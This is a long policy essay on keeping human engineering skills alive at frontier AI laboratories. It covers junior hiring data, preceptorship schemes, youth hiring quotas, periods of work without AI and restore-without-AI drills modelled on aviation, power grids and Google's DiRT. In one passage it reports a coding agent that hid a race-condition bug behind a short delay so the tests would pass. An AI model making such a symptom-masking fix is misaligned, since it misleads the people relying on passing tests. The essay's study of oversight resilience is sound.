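Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger, doctoral students at Harvard, compared about 10,600 American companies that had adopted AI with 274,000 others. They counted a company as an adopter if it had advertised for people to build generative AI into its operations. Junior employment fell in both groups after early 2023, but over six quarters it fell 7.7% further at the adopters, according to Hindustan Times' *Can AI replace junior workers?*. Senior hiring showed no such gap. The adopters mostly slowed hiring rather than dismissing people. Because they had chosen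 to adopt AI, they may have differed from the other companies in ways that affected hiring. They also employed only 17% of the workers in the sample.

None of this has yet shown up in national unemployment. Peter McCrory, an economist at Anthropic and one of the four people behind its employment study, wrote in July 2026 that he saw no significant effect of AI on the American labour market, Fortune reported. An earlier paper he co-wrote found tentative evidence of slower hiring of 22- to 25-year-olds into the jobs most exposed to AI, according to TechInformed. Both findings can be true, because software companies can stop hiring graduates without much effect on an economy of 160 million workers.

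The case that AI is the cause is stronger at Anthropic, which has tripled in size and so is not short of money. In an April 2026 survey, around a third of Anthropic's machine-learning managers and a fifth of its software-engineering managers said they were hiring less because of AI. *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, reports that the effect was especially strong for performance engineers, who make training and other heavy computing jobs run faster. One interviewee said the team's needs had changed almost overnight. Performance engineering takes long practice to learn, and a team that lost its AI agents would badly need people who could do it.

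Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the magazine *Reason* that experienced researchers used to need large teams to run their experiments, and that Claude now does much of that work. The company therefore hires more people with long experience, he said, because "the returns on intuition are much greater than before" (The Decoder, *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI*). Hiring this way is sensible for any single employer, but somebody has to employ people while they acquire that intuition.

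Even so, Anthropic's account is open to doubt, because a company growing this fast needs people who can lead new teams at once and would probably have hired more senior staff even without AI. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026), which relies on a *Guardian* article, reports that outside researchers also questioned the framing of the study and the motives behind it, given how soon the company was expected to list its shares. Still, the hiring figures come from personnel records, which are harder to embellish than claims about productivity.

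By contrast, IBM's head of human resources, Nickle LaMoreaux, said in February 2026 that the company would triple entry-level hiring in the United States that year, including for jobs that people assume AI can do. She argued that a company that stops hiring juniors will later run short of mid-level staff and have to hire them from competitors at a higher cost. IBM did not disclose the number it was tripling, so the promise is hard to judge. It also changed the jobs so that junior developers spend less time on routine coding and more with customers. This may make them useful employees, but it gives them less practice at building software than their predecessors had.

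### Preceptorship

*Redefining the Software Engineering Profession for AI*, by Russinovich and Hanselman, contains the most detailed proposal for training beginners in these conditions. It draws on projects at Microsoft and covers software engineering in general, but does not deal with machine-learning research. Russinovich and Hanselman argue that coding agents make senior engineers much faster but slow juniors down, because a junior can't tell when the agent is wrong. In their example, a program crashed because two operations sometimes ran in the wrong order. The agent inserted a short delay, which could hide the bug from the tests but did not fix it. A junior who saw the tests pass might well have accepted the change.

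Under one proposal, companies would keep hiring juniors and accept that this will reduce a team's output at first. Each junior would join a real product team under a preceptor, an experienced engineer trained for the role, who would look after three to five juniors. Traditional software organisations often have about ten juniors to each technical lead, so the proposal would require two to three times as many experienced people for the same intake.

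The junior takes part in everything the preceptor does with AI, including writing instructions for the agent, debugging and reviewing. The preceptor explains aloud the judgements that experts usually make silently, such as why a fix that passes every test is still a bad one. The company judges juniors by what they learn rather than how much code they deliver. Russinovich and Hanselman expect this arrangement to last at least a year, and longer for complicated products.

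The coding assistant would have a mode for beginners. By default it would ask questions and let the junior attempt a solution before it wrote any code. It would then explain its own code, quiz the junior on the main decisions, and keep a record of strengths and weaknesses. The Trio experiment offers some indirect support for this mode, since the few programmers who asked AI only about concepts learned about as much as those without it. Preceptors could read the juniors' conversations with the assistant to see where they were struggling, but juniors who know that an assessor will read every question may take the embarrassing ones to a private chatbot.

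Russinovich and Hanselman call mentoring a professional responsibility but do not mention any reward for it, such as extra pay, credit towards promotion or a reduction in other work. This is a serious gap, because AI has made a senior engineer's time more valuable. Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* reports that Anthropic's engineers each made about 5.1 times as many code commits (saved sets of changes) in May 2026 as in December 2025, and that the company's interactive Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for a person. Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention now limits how much the agents can do. An engineer who spends a day a week mentoring juniors leaves agents idle that day, and a manager who looks only at output will notice the lost work.

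A laboratory that wanted preceptorship to last would need to count it as part of the job. For example, though this is not part of the proposal, it could give each preceptor a lighter delivery target and make promotion to the most senior grades depend on having trained juniors who later did well. It would also have to stop managers from moving preceptors to other work whenever a deadline approached.

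Nobody has yet published a trial of the scheme. Its main support is the argument about the supply of experts and the experiments on learning with AI. The scheme protects the supply of engineers, but it doesn't guarantee that any of them can work without AI. Because its juniors use AI from the first day, they could become excellent at directing coding agents without ever having repaired a system alone.

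### What legal quotas have achieved

Russinovich and Hanselman rely on companies to act in their own long-term interest. But a company may reasonably decide to let others train juniors and hire them afterwards, so a government that wanted more juniors might have to require companies to take them on. Wilmers and colleagues, quoted in Mint's *AI automation reshapes recruitment as Anthropic sees entry-level hiring drop to 9%*, observe that "Employment protections for incumbents will not benefit those not hired to begin with". They call on governments to provide retraining and income support, which would help people who can't find junior jobs but would not create more of those jobs.

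France, Belgium and South Korea have all used quotas for trainees or young workers. None of the three had machine learning in mind.

| Quota | Employers covered | Requirement | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, apprenticeship threshold | Companies with 250 or more employees | Apprentices and similar trainees must make up 5% of staff | A surcharge of 0.05% to 0.6% of payroll, which rises with the shortfall and is highest for companies with 2,000 or more employees |
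| Belgium, Rosetta Plan, from 2000 | Private companies with 50 or more employees | Young recruits must equal 3% of staff | About €75 a day for each missing person |
| South Korea, youth quota, mandatory from 2014 | Public institutions and local public enterprises | New young recruits must equal 3% of approved posts each year | The government publishes the names of institutions that fail and marks them down in performance reviews |

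The French surcharge ranges from very little for a company just short of 5% to the full 0.6% for a very large one with almost no apprentices. Some companies pay it instead of meeting the quota. Doctoral students whom a company employs under CIFRE, a state-backed research scheme, count towards the threshold, so a French laboratory could partly comply by hosting people who are learning to do research. The number of new apprentices in France more than doubled between 2018 and 2023. But in those years the government also introduced generous hiring subsidies and made it easier to open training centres, so the quota probably explains only a small part of the increase.

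Belgium's Rosetta Plan, named after a 1999 film about a teenager desperate for a job, set employers a quota of young workers. Employers could count young people they would have hired anyway, so the quota put pressure mainly on companies that hired unusually few. Belgium also cut employers' social security contributions for young recruits with few qualifications. Youth unemployment fell in the plan's first year and was rising again by 2003, broadly following the economic cycle, so it is hard to credit the plan with a lasting effect.

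South Korea does not fine institutions that miss its quota, yet roughly four in five meet it in a typical year. Public bodies care about their performance reviews because bonuses depend on them, and a private laboratory would not have the same incentive. The government had planned to count only people up to 29 toward the quota, but it raised the limit to 34 after older job-seekers objected that the law shut them out.

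Colombia provides better evidence than any of these three. In the early 2000s it began requiring companies either to pay a fee or to take on apprentices, in numbers that rose in steps with the size of their workforce. *Unwilling to Train?* (Caicedo, Espinosa and Seibold, 2022) uses those steps to study how companies reacted. Companies in low-skill sectors wanted more apprentices, who were cheap to employ, and some grew just enough to qualify for another. Companies in high-skill sectors wanted fewer, and many stayed just below the next step or paid the fee. Caicedo and colleagues estimate that training is expensive for many high-skill employers, but they still find large overall benefits from expanding it.

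Frontier laboratories are among the most high-skill employers, so the Colombian result suggests that they would resist. They could hardly avoid the requirement by shrinking below a threshold of a few hundred employees, but they could afford to pay instead of complying. At the Belgian rate, a hypothetical laboratory that fell 66 juniors short would owe about €1.8 million a year. In France, a hypothetical laboratory with 3,000 employees, a payroll of €1 billion and no apprentices would owe €6 million. Either bill would be negligible for a company that competes for experienced researchers with multimillion-dollar offers. The money could still be useful if the state spent it on training elsewhere, as it does with a training levy, but it would not put beginners into laboratories.

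The existing quotas are also too low to have much effect on a laboratory. Juniors made up 14% of Anthropic's technical staff, and technical staff made up 56% of the company, so junior technical employees were nearly 8% of the whole workforce. If France counted them as it counts apprentices, Anthropic would pass the 5% test while hiring juniors for only 9% of its new technical posts. A quota for this purpose would need to apply to technical staff alone, and probably to recruitment as well as headcount. A recruitment quota would show a change in hiring policy early, but it would have no effect on a company that stopped hiring. A headcount quota would still apply to that company, which would have to replace its juniors as they gained experience.

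### What a 20% share would mean for one laboratory

If a laboratory makes 600 technical hires a year and 9% are juniors, it hires 54 juniors. Raising the share to 20% would bring that to 120, or 66 more. The additional juniors would need 14 preceptors at five juniors each, or 22 at three each. This illustration is based on Anthropic's recent share of junior hires and the ratios that Russinovich and Hanselman suggest.

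The 54 juniors the laboratory already hires deserve preceptors too, so it would need between 24 and 40 for all 120. If training took 18 months instead of a year, each intake would overlap with the next, and the laboratory would have about 180 juniors in training at a time and need 36 to 60 preceptors. It seems feasible to find that many good teachers among several thousand technical staff, but it would be much harder to find them in the few teams that run the largest training jobs, whose knowledge a laboratory would miss most in an emergency.

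If the total stayed at 600, the laboratory would also hire 66 fewer experienced people. Managers would feel that loss more than the loss of the preceptors' time, because even 22 preceptors giving up a quarter of their working week would equal only five or six full-time engineers. A laboratory could avoid losing experienced recruits by adding the 66 places to the 600, but this would cost more money.

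A share of 20% is still below the 27% that Anthropic reported for early 2025, so it's hardly an extreme demand. Whether 66 more juniors a year is enough depends on the purpose. Keeping a laboratory's systems running during an AI shutdown would take perhaps a few dozen people, and one or two intakes could supply them once the juniors had enough experience. Careful human supervision on every team would take far more people. The laboratory would also have to allow for some juniors leaving for competitors once they were trained.

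### Writing a rule that is hard to evade

A laboratory could meet a quota on paper by calling an engineer with five years' experience a junior. Westby and colleagues found that experience requirements rose mainly because employers asked for more under existing job titles, not because the mix of titles changed. A quota based on titles would therefore weaken even if no employer meant to cheat. The rule should instead define juniors by experience, for example as anyone with less than three years of paid technical work on the day they start. An auditor could check that against tax or payroll records.

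Counting experience also avoids problems with counting age. It admits a 45-year-old who has retrained, and in the United States it carries less legal risk, because federal law forbids employers to reject applicants over 40 because of their age. But it leaves open how to treat people with new doctorates. Someone who has just finished five years of research on language models may have no paid technical experience. A laboratory could fill all 120 places with such people, taking many of them from the universities that are supposed to supply independent checkers. A rule could limit them to half the places, but excluding them would be a mistake, since they too have to learn how to run training jobs on thousands of processors.

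The laboratory could also manipulate the count. If the quota is 20% of hires, it could buy a start-up with 50 senior engineers, or engage them as contractors, and leave them out of the calculation unless the rule includes them. It could count juniors at a data-labelling subsidiary unless the rule covers only people who work on training, evaluating or running models. It might also hire beginners in December and let them go in March. The simplest defence is to count juniors only after they have worked for a full year under a named preceptor who has no more than five juniors. That would also make it harder to meet the quota with many summer interns.

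Juniors who never work unassisted are the more difficult problem, because a company could have them without trying to evade the rule. It could hire 120 real beginners, teach them well and let them use coding agents all day. To prevent this, the rule could count a junior only after, say, 300 hours of unassisted work on the laboratory's real systems (about 15% of a working year) and a practical examination without AI. No study has established the right number of hours, and a government would do better to start with a modest figure and adjust it based on the examination results.

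Somebody would have to supervise those hours and the examination, because many participants in the Trio pilots used AI after being told not to. A company can switch off the agents on its own machines but can't easily see what a junior does on a private phone. The preceptor is in a good position to judge whether a junior understands the work, but is employed by a company that needs the junior to pass. An outside examiner could question a random sample of juniors about code they claimed to have written, much as universities question doctoral candidates about their theses. The examiner would need to see confidential systems, and the laboratory would probably object.

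The same requirement should arguably apply to preceptors. An engineer who has stopped writing code can teach a junior a lot about directing agents, but may no longer be the best person to show how to find a fault by hand. If preceptors did some of the 300 hours alongside their juniors, the practice would help maintain their own skills, and the laboratory would get more from the time they spent away from other work.

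## Scheduled periods of work without AI

Unassisted rotations are scheduled periods in which people do real work without AI. They could help both juniors and engineers who learned their trade before AI but have since stopped practising it. Requiring 300 unassisted hours of every junior does not help the second group, and it leaves open what juniors would do in those hours. Each group needs a different kind of rotation. Juniors have to build their skills, and the closest models are proposals for training scientists. The experienced engineers have to maintain theirs, which is what the US aviation regulator wants airline pilots to do.

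### Building a skill

In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, Heidari and Mohseni (2026) argue that early-career researchers in every science should choose methods, run experiments, fix errors and interpret results without AI until they can do so competently. Senior colleagues would judge when a researcher is competent, instead of requiring a fixed amount of practice. Heidari and Mohseni reason that even if AI does research better than people, a scientific community must keep the ability to explain, challenge and correct what it claims to know.

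A competence threshold is fairer than a count of hours, since people learn at different speeds, but a manager at a company who needs a junior's output has a reason to declare the junior competent early. Heidari and Mohseni also do not prescribe regular practice for senior researchers, who may delegate more as their careers progress. If skill decays without practice, someone who meets the threshold at 27 may no longer be able to do the work at 40.

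The most concrete suggestion is that trainees reproduce known results by hand. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) make it in an appendix they call speculative, in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*. They want reproduction and hands-on experiments to become central to research training, even where a model has already predicted the outcome accurately. They point out that schools kept teaching arithmetic after calculators arrived, and that somebody needs enough tacit knowledge to judge an AI system's surprising claims. Their main example is the search for better battery materials, where researchers learn from practice which recipes fail and which measurements are misleading.

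Reproducing published results may suit machine learning especially well, because a faulty training run can finish without an error message, and the published result gives the trainee something to compare against. If a small language model's error stops falling before it reaches the published level, the trainee knows there is a fault and can keep looking for it until the curves match. However, the code for well-known results is usually public, so a trainee could copy the answer without any help from AI. Reproduction also gives no practice in deciding which experiments are worth running.

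At least one machine-learning course already teaches in roughly this way. In CS336, Stanford's course on building language models from scratch, students write the model and its training code themselves. The spring 2025 rules allowed them to ask a chatbot about low-level programming or general concepts but not to have it solve the problem, and strongly encouraged them to turn off AI autocomplete. This resembles the concepts-only use of AI that was associated with good scores in the Trio experiment. However, the work is not fully unassisted, and a student who has relied on a chatbot for explanations would still lack that help during a shutdown.

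People disagree about which tasks teach the most. In *AI for Auto-Research*, Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026) would leave mechanical and repetitive tasks to AI and keep judgement and interpretation for people. They warn that a junior who delegates the planning of experiments may never learn what makes evidence decisive. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), however, juniors also learn from apparently routine tasks such as writing code and inspecting data. An agent can summarise several hundred training examples in minutes, but reading them one by one is a good way to discover that some of the labels are wrong. A beginner's rotation should include some of this routine work, though it need not include much, because inefficient work, according to the same paper, isn't worth keeping merely to preserve jobs.

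### Keeping a skill

Airline pilots can all fly by hand, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, estimates that automation is on for about 90% of flight time. *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards*, a January 2016 audit by the US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, reported that pilots who usually fly with automation can make errors when something unexpected happens or when they have to take over, as recent accidents had shown.

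The FAA requires training in manual flying but leaves practice on ordinary flights to airlines and pilots. Its 2013 rule on crew training, *Qualification, Service, and Use of Crewmembers and Aircraft Dispatchers*, emphasises manual handling and stall recovery. *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency*, a 2017 FAA safety alert, advises airlines to permit and encourage pilots to fly by hand when conditions allow, occasionally for a whole departure and arrival, and potentially for an entire flight. The captain decides case by case, considering the weather, traffic, time of day and the crew's experience.

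The FAA wants pilots to practise flying by hand with various combinations of automation, such as steering manually while the system still controls engine power. It does not want airlines to set quotas, such as ten hours of manual flying a month, without scientific evidence for the number.

The FAA had little idea whether airlines were following such advice. Three years after it first encouraged manual flying in a January 2013 alert, the auditors found that it wasn't well placed to determine how often airline pilots got the chance to fly by hand, as PBS's *Government not ensuring airline pilots' skills are sharp* reported. It also lacked a sufficient process for assessing their manual skills, according to AIN's *DOT IG Stresses Manual Flying Skills, Pilot Monitoring* (2016). The FAA later drew up a questionnaire, *SAFO Survey for Training*, to ask 324 respondents what they had done about the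 2017 alert. Their answers could show what policies airlines had adopted, but not whether pilots flew better as a result.

The evidence that practice helps is weaker still. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), an advisory circular without the force of law, draws on studies of accidents and incidents. These studies are good evidence that weak manual skills can be dangerous, but they don't show how much voluntary practice strengthens those skills or how often a pilot needs it. Laboratories could therefore borrow a well-considered design for practice from aviation, but they would still lack proof that practice works.

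According to the circular, accident reports show a pattern of pilots making manual errors during abnormal events because of weak cognitive skills, such as assessing a situation and deciding what to do. This strengthens the comparison with engineering, since an engineer facing a failed training run needs the same kind of skill, and typing code quickly would be of little use.

### How a laboratory could run a rotation

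The table gives a hypothetical example of each kind of rotation, assuming a working year of 2,000 hours.

| | Beginner | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Every junior, in the first year | Engineers who would run systems in a shutdown, or whose reviews other teams rely on |
| Time | 300 hours: four weeks at the start, one week in each later quarter, and 20 hours for tests and discussion | 100 hours a year, in five stretches of two and a half days |
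| Tasks | Reproduce a published result on a small model, then make repairs to the laboratory's own training code | Diagnose real failures and change the team's current code, including parts that agents wrote |
| Supervision | A preceptor, who explains what went wrong | Another engineer on a rotation, who reviews the changes without AI |
| Purpose of the test | To decide whether the junior has reached the required standard | To compare the engineer with earlier results |

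Seniority is only a rough guide to who needs which rotation. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes findings from a retreat on the future of software engineering, published by the consultancy Thoughtworks. Participants worried less about juniors than about mid-level engineers who joined during the hiring boom and may lack the fundamentals. They discussed apprenticeships, rotation programmes and lifelong learning as remedies, but did not specify work without AI, and they acknowledged that no organisation had solved the problem. Their views are anonymous and no substitute for data. But a laboratory could give everyone a short test without AI at the start, and place an engineer with eight years' experience but weak fundamentals in the beginner's rotation, because that engineer does not yet have the fundamentals to maintain.

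The experts work without AI for days at a time, rather than an hour a week, because serious faults take days to diagnose. Each person also needs time to catch up on changes to the code since their last period without AI. Five short periods should keep that knowledge fresher than one long period would, but the number five is a guess.

Participants would keep their ordinary tools and could still ask colleagues for help. They could use autocomplete to finish a function's name but not to write the next ten lines, because that is generative AI. The laboratory would have to hide the AI-written answers that many search engines now put above their results. A colleague could explain how a system works but couldn't pass the question to Claude and read out the reply. Code that agents wrote earlier would stay in place, because participants may one day have to repair it without the agents.

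A laboratory could also copy the pilots' mixed settings. In some weeks, a beginner's assistant could answer questions about concepts but write no code. An expert could write and debug a change alone, then learn from any mistakes an AI reviewer found in it. Such periods might teach as much as a complete ban and annoy people less, but only fully unassisted periods would show whether someone could work through a shutdown.

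### Enforcement and testing

Laboratories can give participants an account with the agents disabled and block AI services on the network, but participants can still use AI on their own phones. Heidari and Mohseni think private AI use is impossible to police, and that rules about how people work belong in courses, examinations and supervised training, where someone can observe them. Elsewhere, they would check whether researchers can answer for their work without AI.

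They propose that students defend their methods orally, perform analyses live, and critique work they have not seen before. In particle physics, *Training for sustainable scientific software in the AI era* (2026) similarly argues that working code has become weaker evidence that researchers understand what they submit, so training should give more weight to validating, explaining and reproducing it. For the same reason, having a manager look over the finished code at the end of a rotation would test very little of what participants understand.

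A practical test for a machine-learning engineer could last half a day. An examiner plants a fault in a copy of the current training code, perhaps a data loader that silently skips every tenth file. The engineer has to find the fault, repair it and explain why the repair is right, while the examiner asks what would happen if some setting were different. The score should count correct diagnoses, time taken and repairs that only hide the symptom. Someone who had secretly used AI throughout the rotation would probably struggle.

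The test would need new faults every time, because engineers would soon tell one another about a broken data loader used in an earlier test. In the 2022 circular, the FAA similarly warns that pilots know many of the standard manual exercises so well that the exercises may not measure true skill. It recommends adding unexpected situations, such as an approach flown by hand from 20 miles out without the usual guidance.

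Experts should take the test on the first and last days of a period without AI, with different faults of similar difficulty. A poor first result followed by a good second one would suggest that they were merely rusty and could recover within days. Two poor results would suggest that they had lost the skill or never had it. Because faults are never exactly equal in difficulty, the examiner should vary which one comes first and average the results across many people.

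### The direct cost in output

The cost of a rotation is easier to estimate than its benefit. Suppose that a person produces one unit of output in an unassisted hour and *s* units in an hour with AI. If the person uses AI all the time, average output is *s* units an hour. If a fraction *f* of hours is unassisted, it falls to *f* + (1 − *f*)*s*. The difference is *f*(*s* − 1), and dividing by *s* gives the share of output lost:

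*f*(*s* − 1)/*s*

The share cannot exceed *f*, because at worst the person produces nothing during the rotation and loses the output those hours would have produced with AI. The table gives the result for an expert who spends 5% of the year on rotations and a beginner who spends 15%. The middle column uses the fourfold uplift from Anthropic's staff poll.

| Share of hours unassisted | AI multiplies output by 1.5 | By 4 | By 10 |
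|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (100 hours a year) | 1.7% | 3.8% | 4.5% |
| 15% (300 hours a year) | 5.0% | 11.3% | 13.5% |

Once AI greatly increases an engineer's output, further gains barely change the share lost to periods of work without it. An expert's rotation would reduce output by 4.5% if AI multiplied output by 10, and by 4.95% if it multiplied output by 100. A manager might still object that AI has made engineers too productive to spare, and this objection is stronger in absolute terms. With a tenfold uplift, 100 hours without AI forgo as much output as the engineer could produce alone in 900 hours, nearly half a working year. Whether that matters depends on the value of the lost output, which may be high for a laboratory racing to release a model.

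The formula omits delays to other people's work because it treats every hour of output as interchangeable. At a fourfold uplift, a repair that takes two days with AI takes eight without it. If a large training run is waiting for that repair, thousands of processors sit idle for six more days, which could easily cost more than the engineer's annual salary. Rotations should therefore use work that can wait, although participants will then get little practice under pressure.

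Supervision also takes time. If a preceptor spends one hour helping a junior for every ten hours of the rotation, each junior takes 30 hours of the preceptor's time, and five juniors take 150 hours, or 7.5% of the preceptor's working year. A preceptor who worked through the problems with them unassisted would get more practice than the 100 hours suggested for experts, and might not need a separate rotation. If fixing a beginner's mistakes takes more of colleagues' time than the beginner's work was worth, the loss exceeds *f*.

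Less output is lost if agents keep working during an engineer's rotation without AI. If they produce a quarter of the engineer's normal assisted output, the loss from a 5% rotation at a fourfold uplift falls from 3.8% to 2.5%. A quarter may be optimistic, since Anthropic's interactive sessions already spend most of their time waiting for a person. The engineer would also return to a backlog of unreviewed changes, and an engineer who checked on the agents during the rotation would no longer be working unassisted.

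### Real work or exercises

Mistakes in exercises do less harm than mistakes in real work. A laboratory can also give the same exercise to many people and compare the results, and it can include faults that seldom occur in practice. The case for real work is that it keeps people familiar with the systems they would have to run. The tic-tac-toe experiment suggested that general skill may not make up for a lack of this familiarity, so a senior engineer who spent every rotation on textbook problems could still struggle to understand the company's current training code. *Training for sustainable scientific software in the AI era* also favours authentic tasks, though it is about teaching researchers to use AI.

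The FAA treats practice on ordinary flights and training in simulators as interdependent, and laboratories would probably also need both real work and tests with planted faults. Real work should take up most of an expert's hours without AI. Failures that involve a whole team, such as the loss of a computing cluster, need group drills.

When engineers do real work during these periods, they should also be able to bring back the agents if a delay starts to hurt other people, just as a captain can switch the automation back on when conditions worsen. They would record the interruption and make up the time later. If half of all periods ended this way, the laboratory would learn before a shutdown that it was either choosing the wrong tasks or unable to keep to its schedule without AI.

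### Resentment and covert use

Many engineers would dislike the rotations. Some at Anthropic already doubt that it matters if their skills decline, and they might see two and a half days without Claude as a pointless test of loyalty to old methods. Others already practise without AI by choice, and the rotations would probably appeal most to engineers who don't need them much.

People use AI covertly partly because of incentives. If a manager compares engineers by how much code they merge, anyone who follows the rule looks slow beside a colleague who cheats. Even in the Trio pilots, where nobody had a promotion at stake, many people cheated. The laboratory should lower delivery targets in proportion to the unassisted hours and exclude those hours from performance reviews. It should also require senior managers who still do technical work to take part, or juniors will conclude that the rotation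 is a burden only for them.

Letting individuals decide when to work without AI, as the FAA lets captains decide when to fly by hand, would reduce resentment, but people might practice less. An engineer with a deadline would lose most of a day's output by working without AI, while a pilot loses little by landing by hand on a clear morning. A compromise is to fix the amount of time people work without AI each year and let them choose the dates and tasks.

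### Whether a few hours a month is enough

Five per cent of a working year is about eight hours a month. The FAA gives a similar figure, ten hours, as an example of a quota that nobody should impose without evidence, and no such evidence exists for engineers. Even pilots, who fly by hand for roughly a tenth of the time, may not practise enough, because the FAA worries that routine take-offs and landings leave a gap in proficiency.

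Pilots also get more practice per hour than engineers do. A pilot could fly dozens of approaches by hand in eight hours, while an engineer might not finish diagnosing one difficult failure. A few hours a month may be enough to maintain general programming skill, especially in people who learned it before AI, but it seems too little for anyone to stay familiar with a large system that agents are changing every day. If so, it would be better to give a small group more time than to spread the same hours over everyone. For example, instead of 100 engineers each spending 100 hours a year, 25 engineers could each spend 400 hours, or a fifth of their working year.

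A laboratory could test how much unassisted work engineers need to maintain their skills by randomly assigning 120 experienced engineers to spend 0%, 2%, 5% or 15% of their hours working without AI for a year, with the same kinds of task and the same tests. If the engineers at 2% did as well as those at 15%, a few hours a month would be enough, and if those at 0% did equally well, the rotations would be unnecessary. With 30 people in each group, the trial could detect only fairly large differences. On the formula above, it would reduce the 120 engineers' output by about 4% if AI makes them four times as productive.

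## Drills in restoring and rebuilding systems without AI

A timed rebuilding drill shows whether a team still has the access, documents, tools and division of labour to run a system by hand, which individual practice can't show. An engineer who can find any fault alone may still be unable to restart a training cluster once the AI is off. The only account with permission to change the storage settings may belong to an AI agent, the instructions may describe last year's system, or two people may each assume the other is checking the data.

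Some of these gaps are hard to spot in advance. For example, if Anthropic's merging software waits for the company's automated Claude reviewer, engineers who repaired a fault by hand during a shutdown couldn't deploy the repair. This problem could probably be fixed in minutes if someone knew about it beforehand, and a drill is an easy way to discover it.

### Precedents in electricity, cloud computing and nuclear weapons

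Power grids, Google and the US nuclear weapons laboratories have rules or programmes for restoring or rebuilding systems, though none were designed for machine learning. Most power stations need electricity from the grid to start. After a total blackout, operators begin with the few generators that can start alone, known as black-start resources, and use them to start the others. The North American rules for this are in *System Restoration from Blackstart Resources*, cited here in its British Columbia version, and its companion *Reliability Standard EOP-006-3*. *Weathering the Unexpected* is an inside account of Google's Disaster Recovery Testing programme (DiRT). The US Stockpile Responsiveness Program pays nuclear weapons laboratories to exercise the whole process of designing and producing a weapon.

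| | Electricity grid | Google | Stockpile Responsiveness Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The calendar | An invented disaster, which organisers stage by shutting down live systems | A standing legal duty |
| Frequency | Two drills a year for each regional coordinator, and a test of each black-start generator at least every three calendar years | Once a year for several days, with routine tests in between | Continual |
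| Participants | The coordinator, with transmission and generator operators | Hundreds of engineers and operations staff, without the usual experts and leaders | Weapons laboratories |
| Pass criterion | The generator starts without the grid and can energise a bus, a conductor that feeds other equipment | The service or process gets through the failure | None in the statement of policy |
| Record | Date, length of test, time taken to start, and any requirement the generator failed | Problems that staff file for repair | An annual plan, with a detailed report to Congress every second year |

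FERC, the US energy regulator, describes the black-start standard as setting out the roles and responsibilities of everyone who helps to restore the system. Its requirements are much stricter for machines than for people. Tests must show that a generator can start in isolation, but an operator has to show only that it took part in the coordinator's drills, and could presumably do so even if a drill went badly. Staff who start the generators need two hours of training every two calendar years. A laboratory that copied these rules would know that its backup tools worked but would learn little about whether its engineers could do their part.

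Two of the grid's rules would still be worth borrowing. A black-start generator must be tested with no outside supply, which exposes any hidden dependence on the grid. A laboratory could likewise cut a team's connection to AI services instead of asking the team not to use them. The generator's owner must also report, within 24 hours, any change that affects the restoration plan. AI agents may rewrite a laboratory's recovery scripts far more often than anyone rebuilds a generator, so a drill team that hears about such changes only once a year would be practising on an outdated system.

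According to O'Reilly's *Google DiRT*, Google's reliability engineers founded DiRT in 2006 because they thought an emergency was easier to analyse when it wasn't real. Google Cloud later wrote that it still runs the tests regularly. For machine learning, the most useful feature of the tests is that they exclude experts and leaders, because a team that can phone the person who built the system is mainly testing that person's memory.

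Many of the failures the tests exposed had nothing to do with technical skill. In the first exercise, only one person found the emergency communications plan and joined the right conference call. More than 100 people called in the next time, and Google learned that the line could hold only 40. During a simulated power cut, a data centre needed to buy diesel for its generators while headquarters was out of reach. The staff didn't know where to find the emergency spending procedure, so an employee offered to put the six-figure bill on his own credit card. In another test, an approvals system kept working, but everyone who could approve anything was in the disaster zone.

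Google also lets a service "prefail" a test that its owners already know it can't survive, which avoids a pointless outage. Owners can't skip a test by claiming that the service would pass. The same rule would suit a laboratory, where a team could admit that it can't rebuild some component without AI, and managers could record the failure without running the drill. Google's tests take up hundreds of people for several days and have caused accidental outages and sometimes lost revenue. The evidence that they help is Google's own account of problems found and fixed. This is good evidence that the tests find problems, but it doesn't measure how much better the company handles real disasters.

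The Stockpile Responsiveness Program addresses the risk that people who only maintain existing designs will forget how to produce new ones. Under *Title 50, §2538b*, US policy is to "continually exercise all capabilities" needed to take a nuclear weapon from first concept through design, engineering, certification and production to deployment, so that the deterrent stays safe, reliable and responsive. *Nuclear Weapons Stockpile Matters*, a chapter of US law, requires the government's annual stockpile plan to cover responsiveness and human capital. The equivalent risk for a frontier laboratory is having staff who can maintain the current training code but couldn't write its successor.

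The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) funds the programme from a much larger account, Weapons Activities. That account received $20.4 billion in 2026, and NNSA has requested $27.4 billion for 2027. Most of the money has little to do with practice, because the account also covers seven simultaneous warhead modernisation programmes and the restoration of NNSA's factories. The 2027 request includes a new subprogramme for design, prototyping and accelerated testing, according to Legis1, a site that covers US legislation. All this real design work helps keep the weapons laboratories in practice, so they depend less on exercises than a frontier AI laboratory would if its agents did most of the real work.

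### A ladder of drills for machine learning

A laboratory could combine these ideas in a series of increasingly long drills, from half a day's work to a month's. The version below is an illustration, and its numbers are guesses that the laboratory would correct after the first few attempts. A processor-hour is one graphics processor working for one hour.

| Drill | Team | Time limit | Compute | Score | How often |
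|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart a failed training run | 3 on-call engineers | 4 hours | 256 processor-hours (64 processors) | Minutes until training resumes correctly, and amount of training lost | Every quarter |
| Find a planted fault in a data pipeline | 4 engineers, 2 from each of two teams | 2 days | 128 processor-hours (8 processors) | Correct cause, a repair that removes it, and number of good documents wrongly discarded | Twice a year |
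| Replace an AI-written GPU kernel | 2 performance engineers and a reviewer | 5 days | 320 processor-hours (8 processors) | Correct results on hidden inputs, then speed as a share of the original's; 50% to pass | Every year |
| Train a small language model from an empty repository | 6 engineers, at least 2 of them juniors | 4 weeks | 1,700 processor-hours | Error on unseen text within 3% of a reference model's, and a colleague can repeat the run from the team's notes | Every two years |

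In the restart drill, the organisers stop a small copy of a real training job and damage its latest checkpoint, the saved state the job would normally resume from. The team has to notice the damage, find the last good checkpoint and restart the job from it. The job's usual owner watches but must not help, and writes down every question the team would have asked. Each question points to a missing permission or unclear documentation, so the list may be more useful to the laboratory than the score.

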